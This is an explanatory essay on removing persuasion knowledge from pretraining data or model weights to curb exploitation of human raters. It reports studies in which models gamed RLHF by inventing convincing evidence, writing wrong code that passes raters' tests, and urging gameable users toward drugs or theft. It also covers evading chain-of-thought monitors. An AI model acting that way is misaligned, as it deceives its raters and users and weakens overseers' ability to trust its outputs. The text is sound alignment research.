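# Removing knowledge of persuasion and manipulation from pretraining data to reduce the exploitation of human raters

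## What is the proposal, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Later, in feedback training, developers reward the model for answers that people approve of, or that other models imitating people approve of. Those people make mistakes, and a model can win their approval by exploiting the mistakes instead of doing better work. The pretraining text includes psychology textbooks, sales manuals, political speeches and much other material relevant to changing people's minds. One suggested remedy is to remove that material, or what the model has learned from it, so that the model might have less knowledge it could use to exploit people.

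### From text prediction to human approval

In pretraining, a model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody decides in detail what the model should learn. It picks up grammar, chemistry and the rhythm of a fundraising letter because they all help with prediction.

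A model that has been through only this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had no later training. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the numbering of calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which has had later training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

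The standard form of feedback training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Lambert divides into three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences from raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that imitates the raters' judgements and can score any answer. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

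A common type of reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula from statistics. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a rater chooses A is one half when the scores are equal and about 0.88 when A leads by 2 points. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Whether A is true affects the scores only by affecting those choices.

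RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a rater checks the answer, and use AI models to compare some of the responses. Lambert says the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. AI judges that learned from people do not remove the problem, since they can copy people's mistakes.

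### Why approval and correctness come apart

Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". One problem is that the preferred answer only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong. Another is that raters have limited time and attention.

Suppose a rater has three minutes to choose between two answers about whether a tenant with a twenty-page lease can leave after six months. Answer A says yes and quotes clause 14, which lets the tenant leave on two months' notice. It sets out the steps under headings and ends with a firm recommendation. Answer B is less fluent and says the tenant probably cannot leave, because of something in the annex. B is right, because the annex suspends clause 14 for the first year. The rater looks up clause 14, finds that the quotation is accurate and chooses A.

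One such choice does little harm. But if many raters under similar pressure choose the same way, the reward model learns to score neat quotations and a firm tone highly. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model produce more of both, whether or not the conclusion is correct. This is rater exploitation, which means gaining approval through raters' errors or weaknesses rather than better work. It does not require the model or the company that trains it to intend any deception.

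Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three kinds of reward. The oracle reward, R*, measures what developers want, such as correctness as determined by experts without a time limit. The human reward, R^human, measures what individual raters approve when time is short. The training reward, R^train, is the automatic stand-in that the algorithm optimises. Raters take shortcuts and approve answers that are assertive, sycophantic or long, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to favour the same traits. An answer can therefore score higher on R^train and R^human without improving on R*. Wen and colleagues observed this with real raters, who approved wrong answers considerably more often after RLHF than before it.

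### Two ways to take the knowledge away

The proposal to remove persuasion knowledge from pretraining data tries to deprive the model of the means to exploit its raters. It leaves the raters as fallible as they were, whereas a more obvious response would be to help them with more time or better tools. Persuasion knowledge here means whatever text teaches about changing people's beliefs, choices or approval. Much of it serves honest purposes, such as helping a doctor explain a vaccine to a nervous parent. The worry is manipulation, which is influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning instead of giving good reasons.

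In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, law professor Martin Skladany proposes "datarails", a legal ban on including behavioural economics and neuroscience research in training data. The ban would cover work on framing effects (people choose differently when the same options are described differently), loss aversion, anchoring, herd behaviour and several other known weaknesses of judgement. AI companies would document their compliance and disclose random samples of their data, and outside hackers could earn bounties for getting a model to produce forbidden material. Skladany writes about protecting consumers and voters, but the same reasoning applies to raters.

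The proposal is a form of data filtering, which means removing selected documents or tokens from the training text before the model learns from them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a typical setup, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It distinguishes a forget set, which covers the knowledge to remove, from a retain set, which covers the knowledge to keep, in this case including biology. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then labels the training text. Developers can remove every document it flags or only the flagged tokens. If they remove tokens, they can either let the model read them as context without learning to predict them, or replace them with a blank placeholder. Removing only tokens might be useful when filtering for persuasion, for instance where a sound article on public health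 contains two sentences about frightening readers into compliance.

Unlearning removes certain knowledge from a model after pretraining. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) counts knowledge, capabilities and behaviours among the possible targets and argues that they may need different methods, because models seem to handle facts and toxic language through different internal mechanisms. Casper's 2023 essay *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, which argues that models should know only what they need for their intended use, similarly distinguishes facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, from tendencies, such as being manipulative. One reader replied that some abilities are neither, such as programming, which does not reduce to a list of facts. Persuasion seems similar, since a model could forget that people adjust too little from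 the first number they hear and still be good at opening a negotiation with a high number.

*DETER* (2026) describes an intermediate method. Pretraining runs as usual up to a chosen point, after which developers interrupt it at regular intervals for a few training steps that suppress what documents from the target domain would teach. This is meant to stop the ability from building up during pretraining, so that developers don't have to remove it from a finished model.

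All of these methods require someone to identify which text carries the knowledge, and this is harder for persuasion than for medicine. Some persuasion knowledge is explicit, in text that describes techniques, such as a sales manual that recommends showing the expensive model first or a textbook chapter on cognitive biases. Other persuasion knowledge is implicit, in text that uses techniques without describing them. A reader can learn something about scarcity from an advertisement announcing that only three seats remain, even if it never mentions the concept. A reader can also learn about persuasion from a charity appeal that dwells on one named child and leaves out the statistics. Someone who had read ten thousand advertisements and no psychology would still know a fair amount about selling, and the same may hold for a model. Skladany concedes that an AI might uncover human weaknesses from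 the ways people communicate with each other, but doesn't consider this a reason to hold off.

### The five conditions

For filtering or unlearning to reduce rater exploitation, five things would have to be true:

1. Models exploit raters by drawing on persuasion knowledge, and not mainly by other means.
2. Developers can find that knowledge in text.
3. Developers can remove it in a way that lasts.
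4. The useful abilities that disappear with it are a tolerable loss.
5. Feedback training does not teach the knowledge again.

The proposal would fail if any one of these five conditions were clearly not met. But each can be met to a degree, and partly meeting all five might still have some value.

The lease example shows why the role of persuasion knowledge is uncertain. Answer A won with a genuine quotation and a confident tone. A model could produce that combination because it had absorbed advice on sounding authoritative, or because confident answers with quotations are common in its training text and happened to score well. In the second case, a filter aimed at psychology and marketing would not remove the cause.

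Research on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, partly shows which behaviors come from pretraining and which from later training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of openly available models from five lineages, covering the stages from the end of pretraining to public release. They placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities, separately from how confident the model had been in its own answer. Every pretrained model already deferred to such claims, more so when they came from a professor than from a source with a poor record. But when a user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason or an alternative, pretrained models largely kept their answer, while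 every version with later training abandoned it more often.

Pretraining text does seem to teach models which speakers to defer to. But the tendency to give in to a displeased user mostly arises after pretraining, which weakens the case that filtering the pretraining text would be enough. Later training may still build on something the pretrained model already knew. Yao and colleagues measured how users influence models, so their results are only indirect evidence of how models influence raters.

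Knowledge of persuasion may be difficult to find because a model can piece it together from many individually innocuous texts, a problem that another reader of Casper's essay raised about hazardous knowledge in general. Widening the filter to catch more of those texts would also remove more ordinary writing, and with it more of the model's useful abilities. How much loss is tolerable is partly a question of values. A further reply to the essay asks that models keep their understanding of what manipulation is and their ability to notice it, which they need in order to warn people about tactics such as guilt trips. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical and public health research and for specialised educational tools, which suggests that a ban would soon interfere with legitimate uses.

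Even a lasting method of removal could fail the last condition, because the model might relearn persuasion from raters' feedback. Unlearning sometimes only hides knowledge, and a little further training brings it back. Filtering can keep knowledge out far more thoroughly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that models without biological threat knowledge resisted extensive retraining on it, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic also used filtering to reduce a model's knowledge of weapons information. But these results don't show whether persuasion knowledge would stay out during feedback training, because a model can learn from ratings that raters like confident answers, while it can't learn the properties of a pathogen that way.

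### The missing experiment and its nearest relatives

A direct test would pretrain two models on the same data, except that one model's data would leave out the persuasion knowledge, and then give both the same feedback training. Raters who did not know which model was which would judge answers that the experimenters had already checked for correctness. The proposal would pass if raters approved fewer of the filtered model's wrong answers than of the other model's, and the filtered model answered correctly about as often. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment of this kind, nor one that unlearns persuasion knowledge before feedback training, so the evidence on the five conditions has to come from separate research on each one.

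The closest experiments add persuasive text instead of removing it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured how far a model shifted people's attitudes. Supervised training on persuasive data increased the shift by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect, while preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers, added nothing detectable. The researchers had not registered their plan in advance, and a shift in attitude is not the same as approval of a wrong answer. Still, the result indicates that a model can become more persuasive by training on persuasive text. Removing such text from pretraining may not reduce persuasiveness by the same amount, because the model may learn the same skills from many of the remaining texts.

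Added text also changes how often a model tries to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on benign persuasive examples raised its score for unprompted persuasion attempts on conspiracy topics from 23% to 59%. On controversial claims, where it was already 78%, the score hardly changed. These scores measure only attempts, so they don't show whether the model became better at persuading.

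The same caution applies when training reduces the behaviour. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, gave models propaganda objectives and found that fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, made them much less likely to produce propaganda. A model that has stopped writing propaganda may still know how to write it. To address this problem, *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026), a study of making models unlearn whole narratives, counts a refusal to answer as a failure and tests whether the suppression extends beyond reworded versions of the original prompts. An experiment on persuasion knowledge would need checks at least as strict.

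Among experiments that change pretraining text, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is the closest in method to this proposal. It varied how much the text discussed AI systems misbehaving, and the resulting differences in the models' behaviour shrank during later training but did not disappear. This gives some reason to think that the effects of changing pretraining text can outlast later training. However, the experiment did not study persuasion, and its later training was not designed to reward the behaviour being studied, whereas raters might reward persuasion.

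## Why did researchers consider keeping knowledge of people out of an AI?

The idea of limiting what an AI knows about people predates the filtering experiments. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked safety researchers to put more work into systems without human models, meaning internal representations of how people think, judge and react. Most plans for safe AI at the time relied on such models. Nobody could write down everything people care about, so researchers hoped an AI would learn it from what people say, choose and approve. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about what else the AI would learn in the process.

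The researchers were writing about artificial general intelligence, a future system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, so not everything they wrote applies to a chatbot. But one of their examples of a human model is a program that accurately predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome, which is very close to the reward model in RLHF.

### What approval is worth as evidence

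Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking such a system to design the public transport network of a new city. The developers first test it on invented cities, then on stranger ones, and it produces sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the developers should trust its plan for the real city depends on whether the system models people. If it has knowledge only of transport, a plan that looks good most likely does so because it is good. If it also models what reviewers like, it could instead produce a plan that appeals to them without being good, and the reviewers couldn't tell the difference from their own approval.

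Bayes' rule shows how much difference this can make:

P(good | approved) = P(approved | good) × P(good) / P(approved)

Suppose half of a system's plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They then approve half of all plans, and 90% of the approved plans are good. Now suppose the system has learned what reviewers overlook, so they approve 60% of its bad plans instead of 10%. Reviewers now approve 75% of all plans, which makes the system look better than before, but only 60% of the approved plans are good.

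The reviewers have lost what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. They compare the system to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject. As the student's score rises, it becomes a poorer guide to what the student knows. They concede that leaving out human models wouldn't make the audit fully independent, because developers who reject a flawed plan, repair the system and try again will gradually select for systems whose flaws they miss. But that selection happens only occasionally, whereas a system that optimises for a model of human approval is under the same pressure constantly.

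Language models in feedback training are under that constant pressure, and filtering psychology out of the pretraining text would not remove it. The model would start out knowing less about people, but it would still learn from feedback which answers score well. The audit argument is therefore at least as good a reason to check the finished model with judges or tests that played no part in its training as it is to filter the text.

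Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, agreed that losing independent audits would increase the risk but thought this mattered far less than getting the training method right. He also pointed out that a system whose plans suit people must already contain some information about what people want, so no system worth auditing would be entirely free of human models.

### Why manipulation is hard to fence off

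Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that bugs could make the first powerful system differ from the one its developers intended. They would prefer such a system to know little about people, because a good psychological model would help it predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. They wrote that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space".

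OpenAI had a small accident of this general kind while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text while the staff were asleep. The ratings contained good information about what people disapproved of, and the reversed sign rewarded the model for producing it.

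One reader thought the phrase about design space sounded like magical thinking. If a police data scientist wanted to predict which crimes will go unsolved, nobody would stop the project on the grounds that the program is close to one that plans the perfect crime. The objection is fair if closeness means that a system that predicts people might start manipulating them just because both tasks use the same knowledge.

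Garrabrant offered a better version of the argument in a conversation with Shah, published in 2021. By then he thought that two kinds of computation are close, in the sense that matters, when an overseer can't easily tell them apart. After twenty years of work on inspecting models' internal workings, researchers might be able to tell computation about physics from computation about people. But Garrabrant had no hope that they could tell a model that represents its overseers in order to help them from one that does so in order to mislead them, because both would contain much the same information about what the overseers know and expect. If developers ruled out human modelling altogether, they would have a rule they could check, and it would exclude manipulation too. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but agreed that it becomes harder when the legitimate task resembles manipulation.

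This is Garrabrant's best argument, but it gives little support to filtering persuasion out of a language model. Predicting the next sentence of a letter requires some understanding of the person writing it, so pretraining on human text normally produces models of people. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI to be much less likely to develop such models in a computer-generated virtual world than from human text and video. A persuasion filter removes a small part of what the model learns about people, and the model would still know enough about them that Garrabrant would expect oversight to fail.

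The filter's designers would also have to separate manipulation from good explanation. It would help that text is easier to read than the inside of a model. But the difficulty Garrabrant described would remain, because a manipulative appeal and an honest one can rely on the same understanding of the audience.

### What an AI without human models could do

Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their case decisive, and they listed four difficulties with it. The most obvious is that an AI that knows nothing about people may be less useful. It might prove theorems or build materials atom by atom, but someone would still have to work out how to use them to make the world better. Another is that human models can be implicit in the task. A transport network is designed for passengers, and even a collection of abstract puzzles contains some information about whoever designed them. People also leave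 things out when they specify a task, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill in the gaps without modelling people. Finally, modelling people may be the best way to do certain jobs, especially those that involve replicating some part of human thought.

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a fairly concrete version of this idea, "STEM AI", in an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger thought such a model would be much less able to trick people and could still bring large benefits, for example in protein folding. But it could not help with alignment research, which requires reasoning about people, so it might speed up the development of more dangerous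 AI without making that AI safer.

Shah would have bet against getting general scientific reasoning from an AI without knowledge of people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, had shown that a narrow system could do valuable science without that knowledge. But he thought that developing general reasoning without letting the AI learn from humans would require something like a rerun of evolution. Garrabrant accepted that such a search would carry its own risk, because the resulting reasoning might be alien and hard to understand. He still wanted researchers to look into the idea, mainly because so few had. Elsewhere he admitted that it had struggled to win support because he had no good answer when asked what to do instead. He sketched one plan, which he called unrealistic, in which an AI would work out how to turn Jupiter into a computer.

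Shah's main reply was that how much a system models people depends much more on the task than on whether people provide the feedback. He suggested a scale from 0 to 10, with tasks such as physics towards the low end and sales and marketing towards the high end. If people rate an AI's transistor designs, the AI will mostly learn about transistors. Garrabrant persuaded him to add the qualification that feedback on how a system reached its result contains more information about the people giving it than feedback on the result alone. Shah guessed, using figures he said he had made up, that feedback on the process would multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten and increase it by about 1% in a marketing system.

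Shah nevertheless wanted to keep that kind of feedback. Supervisors who examine an AI's reasoning may catch a bad method before it does damage, but the AI is likely to learn about them in the process. Developers who insisted on avoiding human models would have to give up this supervision, and Shah thought good oversight was far more likely to lead to safe AI than keeping the AI ignorant of people.

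Shah's point about tasks applies readily to chatbots. A chatbot has to satisfy the person it is talking to, so many of its conversations are closer to marketing than to physics. Training would therefore reward a chatbot for learning about that person, whatever books the developers had removed. His point also suggests that developers could address the problem without a filter, by taking more of the training signal from tasks that a program can check, as they already do with mathematics and code. Shah favoured steering AI towards science and engineering and away from marketing.

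### Honest answers and human answers

Another reason for hiding people from an AI is that training might otherwise teach it to predict their answers instead of reporting what it knows. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Paul Christiano (2021) supposes that developers train an AI to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. They train it on questions that people can answer reliably. The AI can do well on these by reporting what it knows, which Christiano calls the intended policy. It can do equally well by predicting what a human would say, or more generally by giving whatever answer scores best, which he calls the instrumental policy. The two policies differ only on questions that people can't answer for themselves. The AI may know the answer to such a question, but under the instrumental policy it gives the one a human would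 have given.

Christiano gives two reasons why training might lead to the instrumental policy. First, the human answers may contain predictable errors, and an AI would then score better by reproducing them. In the lease example, a model that tells hurried raters what they will conclude from clause 14 scores higher than one that explains the annex. Second, an AI that already predicts people as part of its task can reuse that ability to answer questions, whereas an honest AI may have to learn from scratch how to translate its knowledge into words.

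Hiding information about humans from the AI would remove this second advantage. If the AI had no human model to reuse, honest answering might be the easier policy to learn. Christiano considered this option in June 2021 and agreed that it would completely solve the reuse problem if the AI had no information about humans at all. But he concluded for three reasons that it probably wasn't a good approach.

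Information about people can leak to an AI through anything they make, because artefacts are evidence of how their makers reason and which concepts come naturally to them. An AI can therefore learn about people without ever reading about psychology. Christiano thought that a moderate leak might be harmless but was uncomfortable relying on that. "Leak" is hardly the right word for a language model, since its training text consists almost entirely of human artefacts. A filter for persuasion could remove sales manuals but leave millions of pages in which people explain what convinced them, complain about unclear answers and praise clear ones.

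The training answers also give people away. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), another of Christiano's posts, describes how an idealised human would answer a question:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what the human has observed, s is one possible course of events, and O(s) is what the human would observe if s happened. The human works out how probable each course of events is, given the observations, and then answers in words. If asked whether there is a cat in the room, the human might say that there was one until recently but it has probably left. An AI that sees enough questions with their human answers can infer the beliefs and reasoning habits that produced those answers. Developers can't hide these while training the AI on human answers, however carefully they filtered the earlier training data.

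Christiano's third objection was that the plan is security through obscurity, a computer security term for a defence that fails once the attacker learns a secret. As AI systems improve, they get better at working out the facts hidden from them. Shah had a similar worry about STEM AI. He thought it might well be safer than the alternatives while only somewhat smarter than humans, but that a far more capable system with its own goals would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly. Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people well, but was willing to return to hiding information if those methods failed.

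Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved theorems about a version of this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their model, an AI answers questions, and an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's best guess. They call an AI robustly capable if it finds the highest-scoring policy however circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the AI can learn, every robustly capable AI becomes an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers the evaluator believes to be true.

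Raters who are short of time make systematic mistakes, such as trusting a firm tone, and filtering the pretraining text does not change which answers they reward. In that respect the theorem counts against the proposal, but it describes an ideal learner that always finds the best policy. An actual model might never learn some of the patterns in its raters' mistakes, and it might learn fewer if it started with less knowledge of people.

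Friedl and colleagues also consider an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. They prove that training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the method is indifferent between robustly capable AIs. Filtering would remove that indifference if the missing knowledge made it harder to learn to simulate the evaluator than to answer honestly. This would be Christiano's idea in a more formal setting, and his three objections would still apply.

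In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) address human error without withholding knowledge of people from the AI. They propose a "Scientist AI" that distinguishes the truth of a statement from the fact that someone made it. Since people lie and make mistakes, the system would treat their statements as evidence and infer why people made them. This requires more understanding of people, including why they mislead each other. It would not automatically solve the problem of fallible evaluators, because Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to such systems too.

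### Removing the tactics

A more recent proposal would remove particular kinds of information but keep the AI's general understanding of people. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger (2024) proposes this to make it harder for a misaligned language model to take control from its developers. His list of things to remove includes "known persuasion strategies", known types of software vulnerability, and known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

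Roger sorts the list by how easily a model could rediscover the knowledge that was removed. He thinks it would be very hard to rediscover virology, or facts about who runs the laboratory and what the political situation is. A model could probably work out persuasion strategies, though, if it had enough time to think. He expects removing these to help as long as developers do at least basic monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A model that learned in pretraining that people follow the crowd can use this without mentioning it. If it had to derive the idea first, it would probably write out some of its reasoning, where a monitor could see it.

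Roger makes an exception for models that work on defences against persuasion, since that work requires knowledge of persuasion. Developers could train a minimal model without any of the specialised knowledge and then add what particular versions need. He considers pretraining filtering one promising way to produce the minimal model, especially as he and Aghyad Deeb had found that the unlearning methods they tested left most of the information in place. But the filter would have to remove enough that a large model couldn't infer what was missing, without harming its performance on related subjects. Developers would also have to get the filter right at the first attempt, because trials on smaller models are an imperfect guide.

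Even then, a model could pick up the missing information from a document in front of it, or use permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. Roger expects rediscovery to become easier as models improve and does not think removal would hold back a radically superintelligent one. Another participant in the debate over human models doubted that such gaps would last in any AI with a general ability to learn, because manipulating people is useful for almost any goal and the AI would tend to rebuild the skill. The same participant thought that detecting when an AI is considering manipulation, and training it to be averse to the idea, was more promising but still difficult.

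Roger's proposal is the easiest of these to apply to current language models. He accepts that they will know a great deal about people, and he aims for a limited period of protection. But much of the benefit he expects from monitoring may not extend to rater exploitation. He is concerned with a model that thinks of a tactic and then uses it, whereas feedback training can produce exploitation without any such plan. A monitor reading the reasoning behind the wrong answer about the lease might therefore find only a discussion of clause 14.

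## Does exploiting raters depend on knowledge of psychology and persuasion?

The evidence on the first condition, that models exploit raters by drawing on knowledge of persuasion, is indirect, because none of the studies varied that knowledge. They did record how models won undeserved approval, which gives a rough idea of what the models had to know. Some of the methods look like rhetoric, but others need only programming skill or a habit of agreeing.

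### How feedback training misled raters

Wen and colleagues ran their 2024 experiment on two models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then. Llama 2 answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Deepseek-Coder wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic puzzles. The raters' verdicts could be reliably checked on both tasks, because people without a time limit had determined the right answer to each question, and each puzzle came with about 34 tests that a correct program must pass.

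The 35 raters who judged the answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

For the questions, the researchers trained the model once against a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and once against a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers first watched how raters worked. Because raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for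 its puzzle.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

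Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The raters did not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on questions from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds versus 540).

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report that when they rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often than under the original rewards. Rater approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this reward ignored the argument, so the arguments were often unconvincing and left raters unsure. These models had the same pretraining as the original ones, and so had whatever knowledge of persuasion it provided. Having that knowledge was therefore not enough to produce much exploitation, because the reward also had to favour it. But the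 comparison can't show whether a model without the knowledge would have exploited raters less under the original rewards.

### A flaw in the question-answering experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) describes a serious problem with this experiment. During training, the program cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the passage.

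The model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one. The main way left to raise the score was to make the arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The same was true when they kept Llama 3.1 but went back to the shortened passages, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. So the original result depended on more than the missing text. They repeated only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study.

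The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the passage followed earlier work in which human judges couldn't read the whole story either. They answer that those judges had other help in finding the truth. Their criticism seems right for ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give a model the text it has to answer questions about. The rise to 65% or 70% probably overstates how much such training would mislead raters. But people did approve those wrong answers, and the experiment shows what a model may learn when it can't earn approval by being right. Something similar could happen without a bug if a task is too difficult for both the model and its raters.

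The correction is also relevant to the proposal to filter pretraining data, because accuracy improved a great deal once the model and the reward model could see the evidence, even though the model's knowledge of people was left intact.

### What the misleading answers required

The programs are the clearest evidence against the proposal. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass all of a rater's three to five tests, whereas the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests.

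The reward during this training came from running two simple tests, with no human judgement involved, so the model could learn which code passes simple tests without representing a rater at all. The people who later judged its programs happened to write tests of the same kind. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have learned to predict how people check code.

The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branches and loops, so raters couldn't follow the logic and had to rely on their tests. The reward did not measure readability, and Chandna and colleagues suggest that the model's limit of 384 tokens may have favoured dense code, which would explain the style without any attempt to hide errors. The model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding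 crashes helps a program pass tests, so the model had reason to learn this too without knowing anything about raters.

The arguments about passages are a more mixed case. Llama 2 invented evidence before and after feedback training, but raters found the later inventions more convincing. One question was about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals. The original model gave a loose argument about publishers' income. The trained model supplied what looked like quotations, with named researchers and sums in billions of dollars, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

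Knowing that figures and named experts reassure people is persuasion knowledge, although a model could also pick up the habit of citing them from ordinary text, as with the quotation in the lease example. Removing this knowledge perfectly, including what the model had learned implicitly, might make the invented evidence less convincing. It might also weaken two other methods that Wen and colleagues observed: quoting selected fragments of the passage, and hiding a faulty causal step in an argument that otherwise reads well.

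Feedback training also made the arguments more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which alerted the rater. The trained model defended one answer throughout, which made its wrong arguments more convincing. But consistency is just as important in a correct argument, so developers wouldn't want to remove it.

### How a model finds vulnerable users

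When feedback comes from users, a model may have information about the person whose approval it is being trained to get. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on risky decisions, and political questions. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations became thumbs-up examples for training, and the worst-rated sixteenth became thumbs-down examples.

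After a few rounds of this, the model was encouraging users in the therapy setting to gamble, steal or take drugs when they wanted to hear that. At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. The researchers then made most of them reward good advice instead. Even when only 2% of users remained "gameable", meaning they gave positive feedback to harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and treat the others properly.

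In the main experiment, the model probably needed little insight into character to identify gameable users. It had notes on each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the descriptions of users' character with hints about their favourite colour. Users who liked red rewarded harmful replies, and users who liked blue did not. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the descriptions. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" in those descriptions may have made it more careful. To exploit the users who liked red, the model only had to learn that a detail in its notes predicted the reward, a link it could not have found in a psychology book.

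In another version, the model got no clue at the start and had to work out from the conversation whether the user was gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Knowledge of people may have been more useful here, because the model had to interpret the user's responses, but the researchers did not test how much it contributed.

There is also some evidence that the model could reason explicitly about manipulation. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write down its motives before replying, it almost always wrote that its harmful advice was good for the user. In one case, however, it also wrote that it needed to validate a drug user's beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy. This suggests that the model had knowledge of persuasion. It is weaker evidence that the advice depended on that knowledge, because the prompt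 strongly pushed the model to give motives and a written explanation may not reflect what produced the answer.

A language model simulated the gullible users, and real people might not reward the same replies. Some settings were also artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. The booking tool kept failing, and users who took a risky action on the model's advice had a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters if even a small minority of real users give feedback like this. That is a fair defence of the claim that a model can learn through training to find such users, but the experiment doesn't measure how many there are or whether their feedback would be consistent enough for a model to learn from.

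A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can only learn what works on annotators in general.

### Agreement as a way to win approval

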